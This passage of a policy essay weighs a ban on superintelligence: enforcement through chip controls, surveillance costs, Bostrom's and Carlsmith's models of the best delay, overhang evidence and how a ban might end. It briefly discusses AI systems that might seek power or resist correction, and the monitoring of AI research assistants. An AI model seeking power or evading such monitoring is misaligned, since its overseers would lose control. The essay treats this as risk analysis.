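The supporter accepted most of this and described an equivalent rule for AI. Scientists could do related work in computer science freely, just as they can build new lasers. The authorities would step in if somebody tried to publish a method that doubled the efficiency of AI training, as they would if somebody started building a laser plant to enrich uranium. Companies would then have little reason to invest. A critic answered that this might greatly slow the visible products but barely affect the underlying research. The world would see fewer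 alarming demonstrations, and so get less warning, while the basic ideas accumulated.

Even if someone invented a cheap way to enrich uranium, governments would have a second safeguard, because they could still track the raw uranium. The corresponding safeguard for AI is control of chips. It would still matter if a new algorithm cut the compute needed a hundredfold, unless the amount fell to what people have at home, which would leave governments nothing to track. A research ban and a chip limit therefore work better together than either does alone, and the main concern is that both fail at once.

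Inspectors can't count on honest answers either. According to Hudson Institute's *From Rags to Enriches*, Iran at first said its laser experiments had enriched small amounts of uranium to about 3%, then admitted in May 2004 to about 15%. Enrichment can leave traces in equipment and material that inspectors can later examine, but an idea for a better algorithm leaves only notes and perhaps some computer logs.

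### Costs, and the charge of a surveillance state

The largest direct harm from stopping chip progress is that computing would stop getting cheaper, which inspections alone would not cause. Branwen expected a halt to act as a price floor on computing, which would hurt poorer countries and makers of products with small, cheap processors. He also noted that people die when economic growth is delayed. Holding the price of computing at today's level for ten years would mean giving up the 14- to 35-fold fall that recent rates imply. Much of that improvement would have gone into AI, and a supporter of the ban may welcome that loss, but some would have gone into weather forecasts, medical scanners and cheap phones.

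A government could soften this by freezing only AI chips, but the ban would be weaker. Krueger replies that consumers have gained little from recent chips anyway, which is plausible for phones but hard to extend to hospitals and laboratories.

The other charge is that a ban would create a surveillance state. Critics called Plan A an "Orwellian dystopia", and Alexander responds to them. Under the plan, data centres would have to register, accept inspections, resist cyberattacks and publish basic facts about their training runs. Their chips would eventually carry software that let either the American or the Chinese government halt them. Alexander distinguishes the direct burden of a rule from the indirect burden of enforcing it, and argues that both would be small, as they are for controlled medicines such as Xanax.

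A month's supply of Xanax costs $14, so inspections evidently haven't made it expensive. He guesses that the rules for chips would raise their price by a few percent. He puts the normal fall in chip prices at 30% a year, which would cancel out a 5% increase in about seven weeks. He expects the chip industry, which now has an average amount of regulation, to become more heavily regulated than about 95% of American industries. The rules on Xanax cause extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages for doctors and patients, but hardly anyone says they have made America a police state. He also says that banks already monitor ordinary payments far more closely than computing would be monitored under Plan A.

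This is persuasive for factories and data centres, because most citizens would never meet an inspector. But he is defending a plan that lets chips keep improving, so he can count on falling prices to hide the cost. That defence would not work for a ban that stopped chips from improving.

The comparison fails for research because inspectors can't count ideas the way a pharmacist counts pills. Plan A avoids this problem by requiring companies to publish their methods, so Alexander never has to defend a law against discovering or sharing one. MIRI does have to defend such a law, and Scher and colleagues point out that the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research. To prevent abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, control shared between several countries and openness about how officials use those powers. These safeguards are reasonable, but openness conflicts with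 the law's purpose, because officials might have to describe a method to explain why they suppressed it.

One critic of Plan A wanted to prevent researchers from discussing certain ideas with one another. A defender replied that this would make it harder for the public to assess the risks of AI, or the evidence that a particular system was safe. It would also be a problem for a ban that ends when experts agree on safety, because they have to talk to one another to reach agreement.

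The same critic had another proposal that fits the comparison with medicines much better. Governments would dissolve the AI companies and make it illegal to form a new one, invest in AI research or pay an AI researcher. Inspectors could enforce this by checking company registers, payrolls and bank records, without reading anybody's papers. The ban would stop large teams and leave hobbyists alone, which is enough if industrial investment is what drives progress. It would also put many thousands of people out of work and, unless the law made exceptions, end a lot of research unrelated to superintelligence. Companies would try to fit their work into any exceptions.

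The comparison also fails for home computers. Alexander himself mentions that the American ban on cocaine led to police raids without warning, searches in the street and sniffer dogs at airports. A government can control Xanax by regulating factories and pharmacies, but it has much more trouble controlling drugs that people make and sell in secret. As long as dangerous AI needs thousands of special chips, controlling it resembles controlling Xanax. If it ever ran on an ordinary computer, a government that still wanted to prevent it would have the same trouble as with cocaine, because people would already have billions of machines at home, which a tax on new laptops wouldn't affect.

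Matthew Barnett's fear of a police state therefore applies mostly to that last stage. Supporters hope to avoid it by stopping research and chip progress earlier, while the rules still fall on companies. They can't be sure of succeeding, because one breakthrough could skip the intermediate stages. The participant who thought a ban could last a century agreed, and said it might be worth giving up substantial civil liberties to guard against such a breakthrough. He would consider that only after governments had taken the basic precautions that work if no such breakthrough happens.

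## What the added years would be worth

If a ban on superintelligence holds for ten years and then fails, critics can fairly call it a mere delay, but they still have to show that the ban's harms outweighed the benefits of those ten years. Matthew Barnett and his colleagues at Mechanize count the people who die while the world waits for an AI that could cure them. About 60 million people die each year. But superintelligence could also kill all eight billion people alive, and lowering that risk by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. A year of delay therefore saves more of the people alive today than it loses if it lowers the risk by more than about three quarters of a percentage point.

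Nick Bostrom and Joe Carlsmith have done more careful versions of this calculation. They mostly agree on the method but use different numbers and reach different conclusions about how long to wait.

### Bostrom's patient

Bostrom is the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book about the dangers of AI that surpasses people. His paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares humanity to a patient with serious heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease eventually will. He prefers this to the usual comparison with Russian roulette, because people who refuse superintelligence will still die of disease and old age, while refusing to play roulette is safe.

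His simplest model has only two options, launching superintelligence now or never. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises average life expectancy when

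(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any *x* below about 97%. The cut-off is this high because the calculation assumes superintelligence would greatly extend the average life. If it added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%.

This sum uses only averages, so it is a poor test of what people should accept. A launch certain to kill 97% of the world's population would also pass if each survivor got 1,400 years, because 3% of 1,400 is 42. Bostrom doesn't propose 97% as a policy, and he goes on to models in which people can wait while researchers make superintelligence safer.

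In the first of these, people die at a yearly rate *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one. The risk that the launch kills everyone starts at *p*₀ and shrinks at a steady rate *r*. The wait that gives people alive today the longest lives on average is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5% a year, or 1/40. The table gives some of his results.

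| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | wait 16.9 years |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | wait 8 months | wait 9.4 years | wait 15.5 years |
| 50% | wait 7 months | wait 2.6 years | wait 3.9 years | wait 4.8 years |
| 90% | wait 8 months | wait 1.3 years | wait 1.7 years | wait 2 years |

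Each year's fall is a proportion of the remaining risk, so a 10% fall takes a 20% risk down to 18% after a year. Waits are longest when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily. If it falls very fast, nobody needs to wait long, and if it barely falls, waiting achieves little and people die in the meantime.

The general pattern is more reliable than any single answer, because the results depend on what people value. If people care 3% less about each successive year, centuries of extra life count for much less, and the best wait for a 20% risk that falls 10% a year rises from eight months to 2.6 years. For a 50% risk that falls 0.1% a year, the best choice changes from launching now to waiting 142 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life today, launching now is best in both cases.

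The best date for superintelligence also differs from person to person. Bostrom thinks people who are old, sick or poor should generally want it sooner, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. If a government gives extra weight to the worst off, as many ethical theories recommend, the best delay gets shorter. He also considers the view that nobody gains much from living past about 70. On that view, the young would have far more at stake and the best delay would be longer. He rejects it because he suspects its supporters are thinking of old age as it is now, with its illness and loneliness.

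Age alone doesn't determine what people want, though. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Haggstrom wrote at 58 that he would rather reach 65 than die in an AI apocalypse. He reads Bostrom's paper as a case for speeding AI up and calls that position abhorrent.

Bostrom says the analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't support any particular policy by itself. In a reply in the comments on the paper, he wrote that, all things considered, he wouldn't endorse its narrow moral view, which counts only people who already exist. According to a note at the top of the online version, he had planned to analyse the risk to humanity's whole future as well, but left it out to keep the paper from growing. Someone who cares about future generations therefore needs a different calculation. Bostrom cites his 2003 paper as showing that, when future generations count, even very long delays can be right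 if they make extinction less likely.

### The risk of waiting

Carlsmith's calculation uses the same principle. Waiting is worthwhile as long as each year takes more off the risk from superintelligence than it adds in other risks, the ones that a safe superintelligence would have removed. If *b* is that background risk per year, the best moment to stop waiting comes when

yearly fall in the risk = *b* × (1 − risk)

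The last factor is there because superintelligence only removes the background risk if it goes well.

Carlsmith gives two values for *b*. For individuals he uses 0.75% a year, which is 60 million deaths divided by eight billion people. For civilisation as a whole he uses 0.1% a year, or roughly a 10% chance over a century that something other than AI, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, ends humanity's prospects. He rounded the 10% up from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 6%.

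Carlsmith's individual figure is less than a third of Bostrom's 2.5%. Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's is too high by enough to matter, but says he hasn't fully worked out why the two differ. Much of the gap seems to come from Bostrom's assumption that the death rate is constant. A constant annual rate of 2.5% gives an average of 40 more years of life, but it also means that 22% of today's population would die within ten years. At the actual rate, a little over 7% would die, plus some more as the population aged, because many people are young and most of them will live for decades. So Carlsmith's figure is much more accurate for a delay of a few years. For a delay of 40 years or more it is too low, at least for people alive now, because most of today's adults would be dead by then.

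With these numbers, a year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from superintelligence by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith considers that quite easy to achieve, "maybe not for decades, but at least for years". He puts a lot of weight on future generations, so he leans towards the lower figure and longer delays.

An earlier model, in Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), also implies that humanity shouldn't insist on perfect safety. It weighs the steady risks of waiting against the one-off risk of launching AGI. Binder was surprised by how easily a launch risk of a few percent could be rational to accept. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even bigger risks, which suggests that a self-interested leader would launch sooner than later generations in his country would want.

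Carlsmith gives a similar warning to supporters of a ban. Some of them talk as if a pause would be worthwhile even if the risk were 1% or less, or as if nobody should proceed without something like a mathematical proof of safety. Under the marginal rule, both positions can be mistaken, because the world still faces other risks while it waits. The Statement on Superintelligence's condition of "broad scientific consensus" could be too strict in the same way, depending on how much agreement counts as broad.

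The background risk may also change during a ban. Each year of waiting becomes more dangerous if existing AI systems make biological weapons easier to build, and less dangerous if narrow medical AI starts curing diseases. Bostrom imagines that researchers become confident of cutting age-related decline by 90% within five years. Launching superintelligence in 50 years could then make sense, because most people alive today would live to benefit. MIRI's draft allows exceptions for medical AI, so its supporters can hope for some of these gains, though Bostrom expects clinical trials to slow them.

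### A worked example

Neither Bostrom nor Carlsmith works through the example below, and the starting numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that superintelligence built today would have a 20% chance of destroying humanity and that research halves this risk every *T* years. By the marginal rule, the best delay is

(*T*/ln 2) × ln[0.2 × (1 + ln 2/(*bT*))]

and zero if the expression in square brackets is less than 1.

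| The risk halves every | *b* = 2.5% (Bostrom's death rate) | *b* = 0.75% (Carlsmith, individuals) | *b* = 0.1% (Carlsmith, civilisation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 years | 4 years | 7 years |
| 5 years | 2 years | 10 years | 24 years |
| 20 years | no delay | 3 years | 57 years |
| 50 years | no delay | no delay | 79 years |

When the risk halves every five years, it falls by 2.6 percentage points in the first year, while the background risk to individuals is only 0.6 points a year. After ten years the risk is down to 5% and falls by about 0.7 points a year, roughly equal to the background risk, so further waiting is no longer worthwhile for individuals. When the risk halves every 20 years, it falls by only 0.7 points in the first year, barely more than the background risk, and waiting stops being worthwhile for individuals after about three years. But that first-year drop is still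 more than eight times what civilisation loses from a year of waiting.

Two people who agree about the dangers of AI can still disagree by half a century about the best delay if one counts only the living and the other also counts everyone who might live later. The speed of safety progress matters about as much. For individuals, the best delay is ten years if the risk halves every five years and zero if it halves every 50.

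MIRI would start from a much higher risk than 20%. If the risk starts at 95% and halves every 20 years, the best delay is about 48 years for individuals and about 100 for civilisation. If it halves every five years, the best delays are still 21 and 35 years. In Bostrom's own table, the best delay is 14 to 17 years when a 95% risk falls by between 0.1% and 10% a year, but less than five years when it halves every year. So if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, and safety progress is slow, even someone who cares only about people alive today could reasonably want a ban that lasts for decades.

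A ban may not last as long as the ideal delay. MIRI's limit would hold for only 4 to 11 years if nobody lowered it and algorithms kept improving threefold a year. But a shorter delay can still be worth a great deal. In the case where the risk from superintelligence starts at 20% and halves every five years, launching today gives civilisation an 80% chance of surviving both superintelligence and any other disaster before it arrives. Waiting the ideal 24 years raises that chance to 97%. A ban that collapsed after five years would raise it to almost 90%, and one that collapsed after ten would raise it to 94%, which is more than four fifths of the possible gain.

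If the risk halves only every 20 years, a ten-year delay raises the chance from 80% to 85%. The ideal delay of 57 years would raise it to 92%, so ten years gives about two fifths of the possible gain, which is still worth having.

These figures assume that whoever builds superintelligence when the ban fails will be as careful as a lawful developer would have been and will use everything the safety researchers have learned. Belrose warns that the least cautious researchers would carry on elsewhere, which is a reason to doubt both assumptions.

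### Whether researchers would make progress

The example also assumes that safety research would continue at a steady pace under a ban, which Belrose disputed in 2023. She argued that researchers learn to align AI by training real systems, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. If the systems stopped advancing, that feedback would stop too, and researchers would be left theorising about machines nobody has built.

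Bostrom's more detailed model includes a similar idea. It divides time into a first phase, before anyone has AGI (AI about as capable as people across most tasks), and a second phase, after someone has it but before they release it widely. In the first phase, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over to AGI. In the second, they can run the AGI itself in a restricted environment, look for ways it fails, and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, then several years at roughly the first-phase speed, and very little after that.

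On those assumptions, the best plan is usually to hurry through the first phase and then pause for some months or a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In several of his scenarios, it would even be right to speed up AI development to reach the productive period sooner.

If Bostrom is right, a ban that stops AI well short of AGI, as MIRI's would, gives researchers the less valuable kind of year. But nobody has measured any of these rates. Bostrom chose them because they seemed plausible, and they hold only if a company with a dangerous system can safely experiment on it and would pause to do so. He says the leading developer is now only a few months ahead, so a company that paused alone at that point would soon lose its lead. A longer pause would need rivals to agree just when each had the most to gain by continuing.

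An early ban is easier to enforce, but research may go faster during a late one. Even if it went twice as fast, an early ban would be worth more provided it lasted more than twice as long as the late one.

Belrose's argument is also weaker against a ban that lets people keep the models they have. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, researchers could still run existing models and retrain them within limits. They understand these models poorly, so they would have plenty left to study. But they couldn't learn how well their methods work on much more capable models.

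That gap matters most to the people who think the problem is hardest. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow modern AI instead of designing it, so nobody can inspect a model and tell what its goals are, and that methods which work on weak systems may fail when first tried on a system smart enough to resist. On this view, good behavior in current models is poor evidence of how a superintelligence would behave, but more years of studying current models might not lower the risk much either. In the worked example, that means a high starting risk and a long halving time, so the ban would have to be very long.

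A supporter of this view could also argue that if superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone whenever it came, delay would be worthwhile even without safety progress, because each extra year would be a year of life for eight billion people. Bostrom's model supports this argument in the extreme case. If the risk is 99% and never falls, the best policy in the model is never to launch.

### Putting AI systems to work on the problem

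Carlsmith mainly hopes that AI systems will do most of the alignment research during the added years. For that to happen, a ban would have to allow access to sufficiently capable AIs and enough computing power to run them.

He thinks campaigners who want to shut everything down often neglect this. They want time for safety research but don't say how anyone would do the research under the ban, or how officials would recognise success. He grants that someone who is very pessimistic about current methods, or who fears that alignment research would reveal how to build more powerful AI, has a reason to leave it out.

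How much AI could help alignment researchers during a ban depends partly on when the ban starts. A strict ban on new training would leave researchers with the assistants that existed on the day it took effect. The ban might be very productive if those assistants could already do useful alignment research, but if they fell slightly short, only better prompting and light retraining could make up the difference while the ban lasted. Governments can't know in advance whether a given model is good enough. An AI that can advance alignment can probably also advance AI in general, so the people running it would need to monitor what it worked on.

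Carlsmith expects automated research to be safe and useful enough to be the better bet, but researchers are only beginning to test AI systems in this role. He also thinks it would be wrong for the AI safety community to give up technical research and campaign only for a ban, because the research could be decisive in some plausible futures, with or without a ban.

### Using the time to make people cleverer

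Yudkowsky and Soares would rather use the time to produce cleverer researchers. Bostrom describes their plan as a team of genetically engineered supergeniuses.

If the method worked on embryos and were ready tomorrow, the first enhanced people would turn 25 in about 26 years. A treatment for adults could be faster, but Carlsmith points out that the resulting researchers would still be few and would still think at human speed.

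He considers one faster possibility, whole brain emulation, which means copying the working structure of a person's brain into a computer accurately enough to preserve the person's abilities and motives. Such a copy could run quickly and in large numbers, as an AI can, but with human values. He thinks the technology is still quite far away. He cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly, so a large increase in effort might speed it up a lot. AI could help too, though researchers would still have to wait for slow biological experiments.

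Enhanced people might not be safe. The reasons to fear that a clever AI would seek power also apply to clever people, and small differences in values could matter more when some people are far more capable than the rest. Enhanced people would probably also need to experiment on real AI systems eventually, which would again raise the question of how to do that safely.

Under the plan, the value of a ban also depends far more on how long it lasts. Suppose the risk stays at 50% for 30 years and then drops to 5% once enhanced researchers solve the problem. Waiting the 30 years raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to about 92% on Carlsmith's figure for civilisation, and to about 76% on his figure for individuals. A ban that collapsed after 20 years would leave the risk at 50%, and people would have died waiting without any gain in safety. With ordinary alignment research, the early years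 are probably the most useful, as Carlsmith argues, so a ban that fails early still helps.

This example also shows when the marginal rule fails. The risk doesn't fall in any of the first 29 years, so people following the rule would give up, even though seeing the plan through would be much better. The rule works only if progress comes steadily and slows over time. When progress might come in one large step, people have to compare the whole delay with no delay, and estimate the chance that the ban lasts long enough to reach the step.

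### Capacity that builds up during a ban

A ban could also make superintelligence more dangerous when it arrives. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the ban, an overhang of unused capacity builds up. Suppose governments forbid large training runs for five years but leave chips and research alone. If hardware price-performance rises 1.43-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, the same budget would buy about 1,450 times as much effective computing when the ban ended. Companies' first large runs could then produce models that would otherwise have come after five years of smaller steps. Safety researchers would have less time to study each new level of capability, and the public would have less time to adapt.

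A ban that also restricted research and chip design would be harder to enforce, but it would leave a much smaller overhang and so be safer to lift. If chips stopped improving and algorithms improved only 1.3-fold a year, the capacity would grow less than fourfold in five years.

The marginal rule subtracts overhang from each year's safety progress. If the risk starts at 20% and halves every 20 years, research lowers it by about 0.7 points in the first year, while the background risk to individuals is 0.6 points. If overhang added even 0.1 points a year to the danger, there would be no case for any delay for someone who counts only living people. For someone who counts the future of civilisation, it would take about 0.6 points a year.

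Nobody knows how large the effect would be. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, published in December 2023 by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, looked for precedents and found none. It drew on 21 case studies from the group's earlier work on sudden technological jumps, and on a database with 135 entries, most of which track a product's cost and output over time. Together these provided several hundred graphs. To count as a precedent, an outside event had to interrupt a steady trend, and a burst of growth then had to bring it back to the old line. The burst also had to come from an important input, such as engines in the case of cars, that had kept improving during the interruption.

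The nearest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 when the war diverted industry, and didn't properly resume until 1963. By then engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, and a jet-powered car set off two years of extremely rapid gains. The record didn't quite get back to its old trend, and progress then stopped again.

Optical cables fit the expected pattern better, since progress followed a trend, paused and then returned to the trend. But the pause happened because the next generation of cable needed three technical changes at once, while earlier ones had needed only one. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, each time engineers found a new design. Neither case shows what happens when a law stops a technology and is then repealed.

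American Prohibition comes closer to that. The United States banned alcoholic drinks from 1920 to 1933, while manufacturing in general got much better and other countries kept brewing and distilling. The author couldn't find comparable figures for the price of alcohol before and after the ban. Americans drank less after it than before, which doesn't suggest that the price had suddenly collapsed.

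In another industry, nuclear power, reactors got cheaper to build in the 1960s until safety rules reversed the trend. Supporters of nuclear power hope that lighter rules would return costs to their 1960s level, but they don't predict that costs would drop at once to where they would be now if that trend had continued.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhang is rare:

- Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, scientists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The halt ended the next year, but strict guidelines replaced it, and the rules have stayed tighter than they were before.
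- A ban drives away investors and talented people, who may not return when it ends.
- A ban reduces demand for the input. AI is one of the main markets for advanced chips, so chipmakers would have less reason to improve them.

The hard-drive industry after the Thai floods fits this picture, since it showed no sudden leap when the factories reopened.

The evidence is still thin because almost none of the several hundred graphs show a technology that a government stopped and then fully released. The study could hardly have found many examples of overhang even if it were common in such cases. Of the few graphs that come close, one shows partial catching up and another lacks the data to settle the question. A comment on *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies* suggested the American navy between the world wars as another possible partial case, though the other great powers' navies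 didn't follow the same pattern.

AI also differs from record-breaking cars in ways that make overhang more likely. The most expensive of those cars cost tens of millions of dollars, and hardly anyone needed a faster one. AI companies, by contrast, would be eager to use any spare computing power the day a ban ended. They also know that larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, so they could use that power to improve AI without first needing a breakthrough like the jet car. AI Impacts concludes that overhang is plausible and worth considering, but that people shouldn't treat it as the most likely result of a pause.

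If temporary bans tend to become permanent, a ban on superintelligence might last much longer than critics expect, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that a ban can only postpone it. Bostrom warns both that a ban could end in an explosion of progress and that it could become permanent. A critic can reasonably worry about either, but the more likely one is, the less likely the other must be.

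### How the ban ends

Overhang would be most dangerous if a ban ended all at once. Governments are unlikely to choose this, for the reasons AI Impacts gives, but a treaty could collapse suddenly if the United States or China withdrew. Each would then expect the other to use its stored-up capacity as fast as possible, which would combine a large jump in capability with the kind of race the treaty was meant to prevent.

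If a ban erodes instead, the first people to get past the limit would be those running hidden clusters, with far fewer chips than the big companies. They would reach dangerous capability gradually, as algorithms improved. But because they would be hiding from inspectors, they might not share their findings with safety researchers or wait for advice. Once others discovered them, governments might drop the ban in a panic and release the overhang after all.

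Governments could also relax the limit in steps. The 1,450-fold gap in the example above is about ten and a half doublings. If governments allowed one doubling every six months, closing the gap would take a little over five years, roughly as long as the improvements took to build up. Researchers would have time to study each level of capability, and officials could stop if a model behaved dangerously. Plan A raises its ceiling gradually from the start, so less overhang builds up. But steps help only if the coalition survives them, and members would see from each step how much money the next one might bring.

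Bostrom's last model suggests how officials might decide when to take a step without fixing a date in advance. They run a safety test each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, going ahead sooner if the system keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing. The tests are crude, and a system's chance of failing each one equals its risk of disaster. A system with a 10% risk would pass three in a row about 73% of the time, and one with a 20% risk about 51% of the time. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but are poor at distinguishing a fairly dangerous one from one half as dangerous. They still improve the outcome in his model, provided officials are willing to change their minds based on the results.

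Ending the delay may be the hardest part, because people in charge have their own reasons to keep waiting. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Officials who are neither old nor sick might always prefer to leave the risk to their successors, who would then feel the same way. He thinks competition between countries would normally prevent this, but a single international body with wide discretion over timing might postpone development indefinitely.
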